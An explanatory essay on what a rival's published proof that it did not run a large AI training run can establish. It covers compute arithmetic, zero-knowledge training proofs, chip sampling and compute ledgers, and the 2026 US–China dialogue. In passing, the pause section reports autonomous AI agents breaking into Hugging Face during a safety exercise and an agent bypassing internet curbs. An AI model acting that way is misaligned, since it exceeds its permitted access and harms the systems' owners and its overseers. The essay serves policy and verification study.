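# Limits of verification: what a rival's proof of restraint can and cannot establish

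## What a proof of restraint claims, and what it is taken to mean

A proof of restraint is evidence that a company or a state publishes to show that it did not carry out a specified AI development activity. The activity is usually a training run, the computation that produces or changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The evidence might be computer logs, an inspector's report or a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else about the underlying data. The reader is typically someone in a rival government or company who has to decide whether to hold back in turn.

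Large training runs need a lot of hardware, so outsiders have some hope of checking on them. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, delivers perhaps 4e14 (a 4 followed by 14 zeros) useful FLOP per second in training, about 40% of the peak that Nvidia lists for 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 1e26 FLOP would take one H100 about 7,900 years. Finishing it in 90 days would take roughly 32,000 chips. At Nvidia's maximum rating of 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 22 megawatts.

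Proposals for international agreements build on that physical footprint. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances, though some would need heavy investment in new infrastructure. It counts rules for data centres among the easier ones to verify.

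Rivals want the evidence because holding back alone would put them at a disadvantage. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for either side only if it has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. That confidence is hard to get because each party to such an agreement would also have a reason to cheat, as David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. People inside the industry are now asking for a way to establish it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

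### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, country B has declared data centres holding 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. "Declared" means that B has reported the sites to a verifier and opened them to monitoring. B now publishes proof that a named run of 1e26 FLOP did not happen in a particular 90-day period. An official in rival country A has to say what this proof establishes.

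Suppose that the proof is flawless. The official can still do some arithmetic. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so at 4e14 useful FLOP per second per chip the declared machines could have performed

1,000,000 × 4e14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1e27 FLOP.

The named run would have used 3.2% of that, and the machines working together could have finished it in just under three days. B has therefore ruled out one particular run in a period that had room for 31 of that size, and has not yet accounted for what the chips did instead. They may have been used the whole time to answer customers' questions, but the proof doesn't show whether they were.

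### Five claims

"B has held back" can stand for at least five different claims, and the official in A should ask which of them the evidence supports.

1. This named run did not take place on these machines in this period.
2. No prohibited run took place on any declared machine.
3. No undeclared facility carried out a prohibited run.
4. B did not reach the same capability by another route.
5. B is not about to overtake A.

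Each claim of restraint is a negative statement about everything in some domain D, namely that no x in D has the forbidden property P. A proof can establish this for every x in D without establishing anything about an x outside D. The proof may also improve A's opinion of B's honesty in general, which can be useful, but outside D it is only evidence to weigh with other evidence.

The first claim is the narrowest. It covers one description of a run, on one list of machines, for 90 days. It does not cover a run with a different description, a machine missing from the list, or a computation on day 91. But it is precise enough that both sides can agree on what would make it false.

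Claim 2 extends to every computation on every declared machine, and it identifies prohibited runs by a rule instead of by name. The parties must first agree on that rule. If it prohibits runs above a certain number of FLOP, they must also settle what counts as a single run and whether further training of an old model adds to its total. Until they do, "no prohibited run" has no fixed meaning, and B can assert it in good faith while A believes the opposite.

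Claim 3 is the first whose domain B has not supplied. An inspector can work through the list of declared machines, but no such list exists for undeclared facilities, which are sites with AI chips that nobody has reported to the verifier. These sites may also be outside B's territory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department's restrictions of 16 November 2026 extend to overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, so Washington at least already treats a country's computing capacity as more than the chips inside its borders.

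Claim 4 no longer measures restraint in FLOP. A fears a capability, and a large training run is only the best-known way to get one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists several cheaper ways for a developer that trails the leader. It can train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), buy the same specialised training data, or adopt efficiency gains that others have already shown to work, and spies can steal secrets or the weights themselves. None of these need show up as a prohibited run on anyone's machines. Better algorithms are another route, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how one might verify limits on research as well as on large runs.

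The last claim also depends on A's own position and on the future. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American companies. Records from B's data centres could not produce such estimates, because they compare two programmes and so also depend on what A is doing. Claim 5 is also only loosely tied to the other four. B could keep every rule and still overtake A because A slowed down more than it had to, or B could break a rule badly and remain a year behind.

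A proof of restraint is most likely to mislead an honest reader here, because A's decision whether to keep holding back depends mostly on claims 4 and 5, about capability and the two countries' relative position, while the evidence B can most easily produce concerns claim 1. A minister who hears "they have proved that they didn't do it" may go on to assume claims 4 and 5 without noticing, even if B has said nothing false.

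Nuclear safeguards have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In that field, a state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing the state should have declared. A declaration can therefore be correct but incomplete. B's proof about the named run concerns correctness. To support claim 2, B needs complete records of what its declared machines did, and to support claim 3, it needs a complete list of facilities.

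Cryptography is better at proving that a reported computation is correct than at proving that every computation was reported. In November 2026 Anthropic described FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that such proofs could become part of a toolkit for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They may, but each proof shows only that a particular model gave a particular response. Proving restraint requires showing that the chips did no forbidden work, and for that the verifier also needs a reason to believe that the proofs cover everything the chips did.

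### The company pauses of 2026

Two American companies announced real acts of restraint in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's came after nearly 700 autonomous agents built with its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise, according to Reuters reporting recounted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement-learning training (in which a model learns from rewards for success) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause applied to work on its latest models that was meant for deployment. Its largest planned run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused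 its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

In each case the company attested to its own conduct. The hold on OpenAI's largest run comes closest to claim 1, since it concerns one identifiable run over a stated period. The other pauses cover a category of training, so they are a partial version of claim 2 for one company's machines. The company itself defines that category, as Anthropic did with "higher-risk". None of the pauses addresses claims 3 to 5, and it would be unfair to expect them to, because they were safety measures and a rival who reads them as evidence is using them for a second purpose.

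The wording of a further pause in September left its scope unclear. OpenAI undertook to halt "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India quoted it in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Press reports treated this as a pause in training its latest models, but "with tool-use" could limit only the inference or the training as well. If it limits only the inference, OpenAI stopped training these models altogether, whereas if it also limits the training, OpenAI could continue any training in which the model uses no tools. A rival would want to know which reading is correct and would need a list of the "most capable models".

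A company's word has some value because employees, journalists and possibly courts can penalize the company for a false claim. But the United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is right that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. These penalties look even weaker to a foreign government, which cannot impose any of them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the use of an independent evaluator in September 2026. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). As the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the evaluator would work inside the company with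 an employee's level of access while a model is still in development. The evaluator would see the training pipelines continuously and test whether the model had crossed agreed thresholds of dangerous capability. Zhao stresses that this is a proposal, not part of current US regulation.

Here somebody other than the developer would make the attestation, which is an improvement on the pauses. What it can establish depends on the evaluator's access. An evaluator who can see every training job on all of the company's machines could assess claim 2 for that company, but one who sees only the flagship model's pipeline could not. The proposal also partly addresses claim 4, because a capability test works regardless of how the model acquired the capability. A model that learned from somebody else's outputs and needed little computation would still fail it. However, the evaluator has to be looking at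 the right model. If the company had a second site that it never mentioned, the evaluator's attestation would be truthful but would cover only the first.

A domestic evaluator may not convince a rival state. The taxonomy *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assumes working domestic enforcement and leaves aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If an American evaluator assessed an American laboratory, Beijing would still need a way to check American enforcement. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong complains that when an American company certifies a model as safe for release, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer made the assessment alone or with other institutions.

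According to Zhao, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the binding rules apply to companies that provide a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, and they don't give outside evaluators continuing access to laboratories. The rules therefore don't seem to cover a model that a developer trains and keeps for its own use, which is the kind a rival would worry about most.

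Companies that signed the Trump administration's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company hires its own auditor, who monitors model safety, not whether a run took place. Competitors would be more suspicious than hired auditors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's models, though only the public ones.

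### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk, but they have agreed on very little that anyone could verify. The dialogue came out of the Beijing summit of May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks it among the summit's most important results. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time that the Chinese announcement did not specify the dialogue's scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which both countries can pursue without showing each other anything about their own training.

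China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that a first session followed in September under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The US administration instead called the talks planned for November the inaugural ones, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September session. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, they agreed on a dedicated channel for major AI incidents and on another round before the end of the year, which the two sides later confirmed for 27 November.

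In November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that, as of 17 November, public statements gave no details of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Such a channel might well prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it would carry only what each government chose to send, and neither side could use it to discover what the other left out.

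The most specific commitment so far is also the hardest to check. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

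On training runs, the dialogue's announced results up to early December contain no verification measure and support none of the five claims. That could change. IFP recommends that Washington use the talks to prepare verification measures jointly with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. In the same VOA report, he suggests that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship currently allows.

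### Three approaches to checking

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, treating the three approaches as complementary, and stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity.

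Judging by their labels, the approaches differ in what the verifier must rely on. Oversight relies on people with access, such as inspectors, auditors or the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes. Proof relies on mathematics and on records that are hard to falsify. Infrastructure relies on the chips and data centres themselves, and on devices that report what they do. The United Nations brief makes similar distinctions, placing audit trails under software mechanisms and hardware attestation in a separate category. It also lists protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information about a site that no inspector knows about.

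The approaches suit different claims among the five. A cryptographic proof suits claim 1, where the statement is exact and the records already exist. Claim 2 requires monitoring all the declared machines, so it depends heavily on infrastructure. Neither approach helps much on its own with undeclared sites, since a device monitors only the chip it is attached to, so the verifier has to rely on people and outside intelligence. Claims 4 and 5 require judgements about capabilities and the state of the race, which no monitoring device can make.

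In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six layers of verification for large-scale AI and caution that many of the technologies involved do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Technical tools would later help to let the machines be turned back on. In the invented example, a shutdown would settle claim 2, because a chip without power cannot train anything. But B would also lose everything else its million chips do, which gives it a strong reason to prefer a narrower proof about a single run.

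## Checking the claim about the named run

Suppose B has published a zero-knowledge proof about the named run. Such a proof always establishes that something exists. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, which has a public statement x, a private record w (the "witness") and a rule R for deciding whether the two fit together. The proof convinces the reader that B knows some w for which (x, w) satisfies R. If x is "this program turns these starting weights into those final weights", then w is the list of all the values in between, and B can prove that it holds such a list without revealing it.

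The claim "this run did not happen" has no witness w, because a computation that never took place leaves no values behind. Neither does one whose records B has deleted. B could prove that the named run does not appear in a particular log of its activity, but the official in A would still have to find out whether the log is complete. Shavit (2023) acknowledges in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that if companies published verifiable records of their large runs, this would not prove that they had trained no other models.

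The official therefore has to infer non-execution from three things: which chips B had, how much work they could have done at most, and what checked records show they did instead. Let C be the most work the chips could have done in the period, V the work that checked records explain, and N the size of the named run. The remainder, C − V, is the unaccounted compute. The run cannot have happened on these machines if

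N > C − V.

In the invented example, C is 3.1e27 FLOP and N is 1e26, so B has to explain about 97% of the computation its million chips could have done. If it explained only 90%, the remaining 3.1e26 FLOP would be enough for three such runs. C also has to be an upper limit, but the example uses a typical training speed of 4e14 FLOP per second. A cautious verifier would assume a higher speed, and B would then have to explain more. Proving claim 1 by subtraction therefore takes nearly all the evidence that claim 2 would need.

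### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's 2023 design is the usual historical starting point. It checks that a run did not happen by sampling chips instead of adding up their computation. It has three parts.

Firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments and takes a snapshot of the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It computes a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the data. The chip stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

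In the data centre, the developer keeps a training transcript for every run. Shavit writes it as T = {M, D, W}, where M is the settings (including the random seed), D is the training data in the order it was used, and W is a series of checkpoints, or copies of the full weights saved during training. For every fingerprint an inspector finds on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to the weights with that fingerprint.

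The supply chain supplies a directory of who owns which chip, so that the verifier can draw a random sample from all of them.

A large run would leave snapshots on many chips. If inspectors find only snapshots that match permitted transcripts, they can conclude that a large forbidden run probably didn't happen. On Shavit's figures, 60 inspections a year among 100,000 chips give a 90% chance of catching a run slightly bigger than B's. The developer has to keep transcripts of small runs as well, because inspectors can't tell from a fragment of weights how large the run was.

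Shavit offers this as a design with open problems. One is that the same chips are also used for climate modelling and other scientific work, and there is no straightforward way to tell whether a given job is training. Until there is, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that the owner lets the verifier monitor.

### Making a record checkable

A developer first commits to its code, data and starting weights by publishing fingerprints of them, called hashes, before training. During training, it adds hashes of the intermediate weights. Developers would normally use a Merkle tree, which hashes each piece of data separately and then hashes the hashes together in pairs until a single "root" remains. Once the root is public, the developer can reveal one document or weight with a short chain of hashes, and anyone can confirm that it belongs to the original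 record without seeing the rest.

A commitment prevents B from changing a record later, but the record could already be false. The verifier therefore has to test samples, and B must not know in advance which ones. The official in A should check when B published its commitments and when the verifier chose the samples. If B published the commitments during the 90 days and the verifier chose the samples afterwards, B could not change its records to suit the samples. If B published the commitments only with the proof, it could first have decided which history to present.

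The simplest test is replay. Jia and colleagues proposed a version in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning, for settling disputes about who had trained a model. The verifier picks pairs of checkpoints that are k training steps apart, loads the earlier one, W_i, and runs the recorded data through it. This gives a new set of weights, W′_{i+k}, and the verifier accepts the segment if

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε,

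where ε allows for the small random differences between two runs on the same hardware. The verifier repeats only a few segments, so the check costs far less than the training did.

Later researchers found false transcripts that passed the original test. Restraint is also harder to prove than ownership, because someone who falsely claims to own a model has only the finished weights, whereas B would have the real transcript to work from and might be willing to spend more on a false one than the run cost. Shavit defined a stricter standard for this situation, "proof of training transcript", and left finding a secure and efficient method to future work.

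In proposing proof-of-training-data, Choi and colleagues (2023) added conditions on what may count as a transcript. Without such conditions, a program that copies precomputed weights out of its "data" and learns nothing would also pass replay, to use Baker and colleagues' example. Some safeguards of this sort fail when the data are generated during the run, as in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task. Shavit saw the same problem with committing to training data in advance.

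Most of B's chips may have been doing something other than training, so replay has to cover that other work too. Baker and colleagues suggest regenerating a random sample of the answers a model gave to users, and rerunning a physics simulation from one saved state to another. Without checks like these, B could explain only its training, and V would stay small.

Replay requires a machine that can see the data. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. A zero-knowledge proof would make that cluster unnecessary, because B could rerun the segment on its own machines and publish only the proof that the values agree. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which a proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the developer skipped an update, changed a setting or used a training example that the agreed policy does not allow.

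*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that replaying checkpoints gives a statistical guarantee, whereas a proof gives a cryptographic one. The cryptographic guarantee covers only the segments that B proves. If B proves only a sample of them, the guarantee for the whole run is still statistical, so in practice the proof's main advantage is that it keeps B's secrets private.

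### What the proofs cost

B would have to sample because proving everything would take far too much computation. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* rates training as substantially harder to prove than a model's answers because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves randomness.

Xia and colleagues attribute the computational overhead to the way these proofs work. The prover rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations over whole numbers, usually modulo a prime, and shows that it knows values that solve all of them. AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, and the proof can't use most of that speed. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters (weights), the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on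 one chip only by working through the model layer by layer.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens of text | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one chip | Xia and colleagues, from the developers' figures |
| One fine-tuning step that trains a small add-on to a fixed model | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself | Xia and colleagues, from the developers' figures |
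| One training step | VGG-11, a small image classifier | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues, from earlier work |
| One token of a model's output, in exact floating-point arithmetic | Tiny models | Over 1,000,000 times the original computation | An informal experiment in 2026 |
| A finished model's score on test data | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered | Liang and colleagues |

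These figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they give only a rough sense of scale. In the invented example, the gap is so large that this hardly matters. If proving took 1,000 times as long as computing, and B could spread the work perfectly over its chips, a run that takes its fleet three days would take about eight years to prove in full.

The million-fold figure is uncertain. The person who measured it was not a specialist and used tiny models with short inputs, where fixed overhead makes up a large share of the total. The proof hid the model's weights but not its architecture. It also reproduced the chip's rounding exactly, and a version that used whole numbers instead was about ten times faster. On the other hand, some cryptographers think each proof must cover all the earlier text in the conversation, which could multiply the work by another 10,000 in a long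 conversation. The experimenter replied that a proof could start from published fingerprints of the values the model had already stored, and the question seems to be open.

Spot checks might be practical even if proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it. If B had to prove one output token in every billion, the proofs would take about 0.1% as much computing as the outputs. There are also signs of faster methods. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's claim to prove 53 tokens per second from a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100, though the claim comes from a blog post that nobody has peer-reviewed.

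Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a model's test scores instead of its training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test material, and the developer proves how the model scores on it. Because the proof doesn't cover training, it takes the same amount of computation however long the training took. A could use it to learn something about the capabilities of a model that B has disclosed, but it cannot help show that a run never happened.

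### The June 2026 architecture

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) presents the most ambitious design for reducing this overhead. It argues that the overhead is high because of how people have built the proofs so far, and cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. With those methods, and on the same assumptions as before, B would need some 4,000 years to prove one run.

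Their alternative leaves the computation on the ordinary chips and uses the proof only to check randomly chosen results against commitments. The trainer first publishes one hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. At every step, the chips compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values per layer of the network and add them to a public chain of hashes. The auditor's choice of samples stays secret until that chain is final. There are three types of proof:

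- A *genesis proof* ties the published plan to real hardware at the start. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the trainer carries out one full training step on them and proves the result.
- *In-training step proofs* test the run as it proceeds or afterwards. The auditor selects a step and some positions within it, and the trainer reruns the step and proves that the values at those positions match the commitments.
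- An *ex-ante attestation* sets limits before training begins, for example on total FLOP. Each step proof then carries a running total, F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), and cannot succeed once F(t) passes the limit. The trainer can also promise in advance that the run will contain no reinforcement learning.

The attestation can show that a run stayed under a limit, so it looks closest to a proof of restraint, but it applies only to the run that has a commitment. If B had carried out a second run without a commitment, that run would have no counter to exceed.

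The title's "is possible" is based mostly on estimates, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did measure how much training slows when it is made exactly repeatable, as their proofs require. On eight H100s, training a model with 7 billion parameters slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192. They also found that when several chips in one server share a single matrix multiplication, the repeatable settings reduce the communication speed between them by 64% to 89%, which is a serious obstacle. A custom program might fix this, but they have not yet built one.

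They have not measured the rest at scale. They estimate a total overhead of 2% to 10% for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters). Proving one complete training step of that model would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost roughly $14,000, assuming a proving speed that they admit may be optimistic. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months if work on thirteen open problems advances in parallel, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

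The riskiest of those problems is backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. The paper's target is a proof for a model of only a million parameters, and it acknowledges that a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign of the protocol. The protocol also needs a faster repeatable version of attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to one another) and a reliable way to match network traffic to the values in the commitments.

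Even if all of that worked, the design would cover only the pre-training of dense models, in which every weight takes part in every calculation. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights at a time, or reinforcement learning, or runs across several data centres. The paper describes the first two as increasingly important at the frontier. OpenAI's pause of August 2026 concerned reinforcement learning, so this design could not have verified it.

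Its guarantee is also probabilistic. An auditor who samples 1,000 steps out of 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of catching a single false step. This matters less for a claim about size, because nobody could fit a run of 1e26 FLOP into one step.

### What every proof takes on trust

Chips and monitoring devices sign their records with secret keys, and anyone who obtains a key can sign a false record. Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so the scheme sends inspectors to look for signs of tampering. The chipmaker and the owner could also be working together, as Beijing might well suspect of an American laboratory using American chips. In the June 2026 design, the key that protects the network records stays on the trainer's side and in the monitoring device, and the problem of collusion between the two remains unsolved.

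The code that checks the proof has to be sound as well. Programmers of zero-knowledge systems have repeatedly left out a condition by mistake, producing programs that accept false statements without warning. Publishing the code helps because A's own experts can read it, but they would still have to confirm that the rule R describes the activity the two governments had in mind.

The hardest assumption behind a claim of non-execution is that the records were captured honestly. A proof shows that numbers are consistent, but not that B's chips spent their time producing them. If the only records came from B, they could describe work that never occupied those chips. V would then be too high and the unaccounted compute too low, even though every proof was valid. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise this danger and want an independent device to observe traffic between the servers.

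An honest developer may also fail a check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips make one undetected error every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so it would contain roughly 700 to 7,000 such errors. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and the two sides should agree beforehand on how many mismatches they will tolerate.

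### When the claim is too narrow

Even if all these assumptions hold, a proof covers only what the claim describes. B's claim identifies the run by name, size and date, and each of these leaves something out.

B chooses the run's name, and even a fingerprint of the training plan identifies a run poorly, because changing one document in the dataset produces a different fingerprint and so, nominally, a different run. The claim should instead describe what is forbidden: "no computation that produced or changed the weights of any model and used 1e26 FLOP or more".

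That wording still misses a run split into parts. Ten runs of 1e25 FLOP, each starting from the weights the last one produced, would all fall below the limit. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can check them. This would also rule out ordinary fine-tuning of older models. A more practical wording counts the total: "no model whose weights received 1e26 FLOP or more, including the training of every earlier model from which it took its weights". The commitment for each new run would then have to identify the checkpoint it started from. Shavit also considers a government that has several companies contribute chips to one run. To cover that case, the claim should add "by any organisations in B, separately or together".

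A limit on "pre-training" doesn't cover any training that B moved to a later stage. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computing, much of it to generate the attempts the model learns from, and B might classify that part as ordinary use of the model. The claim should cover "all stages of training, including the generation of training data". B could promise this today, but the methods described above would give it little way to prove it had kept the promise.

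A total in FLOP can also miss training computation because it leaves out arithmetic on whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention that current chips can use such arithmetic for training. They know of no frontier model pre-trained entirely this way, but such a run would add almost nothing to the total. Counting "arithmetic operations in any number format" would include it.

The dates leave out a run that ended the day before the period began. To cover such a run, B would have to make a claim about the models it holds instead of the training it did, such as "on day 90, B holds no model above the limit, whenever it was trained". B could support that claim by committing on the first day to a list of all its existing models and the computing used to train each one, although the commitment would only fix the list and could not show that it was complete. What B could do with an older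 model is a separate question. A run that straddles the first day requires the same kind of claim, because the computing on each side of that day might fall below the limit even if the total does not.

With all these changes, B's statement would read roughly, "On day 90, no organisation in B holds a model whose weights, including any it inherited, received 1e26 or more arithmetic operations on the declared machines, in any number format and at any stage of training, including the generation of training data." The statement no longer mentions a named run. To support it, B would have to account for almost everything its declared machines did in the 90 days and produce records for the models it already had at the start of that period.

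## Accounting for everything the declared data centres did

To support that broader statement, B needs a ledger that compares the checked work with everything its declared chips could have done, to show how much compute remains unaccounted for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses the term "compute accounting" for signed measurements of the computation in a training run. B's ledger must also cover the rest of the chips' time.

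The ledger is easier to keep in chip-hours than in FLOP. A chip that is writing out a model's answers spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory, so it performs far fewer operations than it could. A ledger in FLOP would show the shortfall as missing work even if the chip was busy throughout. B's million chips had 2,160 million chip-hours in the period, and the named run would have taken about 69 million of them, which is again 3.2%. Suppose B submits this invented ledger:

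| Use of the chips | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 1,512 | 70% |
| Declared training runs below the limit | 259 | 12% |
| Small experiments | 130 | 6% |
| Scientific computing | 86 | 4% |
| Repairs and idle time | 65 | 3% |
| Unaccounted | 108 | 5% |

Even if the first five lines are all true, the ledger doesn't exclude the named run, because the 108 million unaccounted chip-hours are enough for one and a half such runs. To exclude it, B has to get the last line below 3.2%, either by explaining more work or by having fewer chips to explain. If inspectors had watched B disconnect half the fleet for the whole period, the run would have needed 6.4% of the remaining hours, and a ledger with 5% unaccounted would have excluded it.

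Counting chip-hours also has a weakness, because the verifier must know how quickly each declared job could have run. If B's software is slow, by accident or on purpose, the ledger shows more chip-hours for a job than it needed.

The verifier also has to add up the unaccounted hours across all sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) warns that new algorithms could let developers train frontier models on scattered hardware instead of in one large data centre. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that when the sites need to exchange little data, the computing and network traffic at each one can look just like non-AI work. If B's chips were split equally among 50 data centres, 5% of the hours at any one of them would be about 3% of what the named run needed, so an inspector who judged each site separately would find no gap large enough to raise concern.

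### Sampling the records

Nobody could repeat every computation in the ledger, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose that each record covers the same amount of work, that a fraction f of the records is false, and that a check always recognises a false record. Then n random checks miss them all with probability

(1 − f)^n.

If B had hidden the named run behind false records, f would be about 3.2%, and 93 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. At f = 0.001%, the verifier would need about 300,000 checks for the same chance. That fraction of B's capacity is about 3e22 FLOP, far too little for a frontier run, but a small share of false records can still matter if B uses them to get the results of hidden work out of the building.

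The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026. The draft sets out a complete design for checking a rival state's data centres. In one of its calculations, 100 dedicated chips in a fleet of 200,000 produce zero-knowledge proofs for about 11,000 requests a day, or one request in 1.6 million. If no proof failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules. The calculation uses the proving speed for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same result.

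The verifier must add the hours that false records could hide to the hours missing from the ledger. Suppose B improved its ledger until only 2.5% of the hours were unaccounted for, and 300 random checks found nothing wrong. The verifier could then be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of the records were false. The total, about 3.5%, would still be enough for the named run. After 3,000 clean checks, the limit on false records would fall to 0.1% and the total to 2.6%, which is too little for the run.

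If replay recognised only half of the false records it checked, the verifier would need 186 checks instead of 93. But B may be deterred well before detection is certain. Cankaya assumes that a cheat wants to stay hidden and will hold back once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. This deterrence requires both sides to be able to tell cheating from a technical fault, a problem he considers unsolved.

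Sampling can't find work that left no record, because the verifier draws the sample from the records. Even a million perfect checks on the first five lines of B's ledger would leave the 108 million hours unaccounted for. To account for them, the verifier needs a measurement that doesn't depend on B's records.

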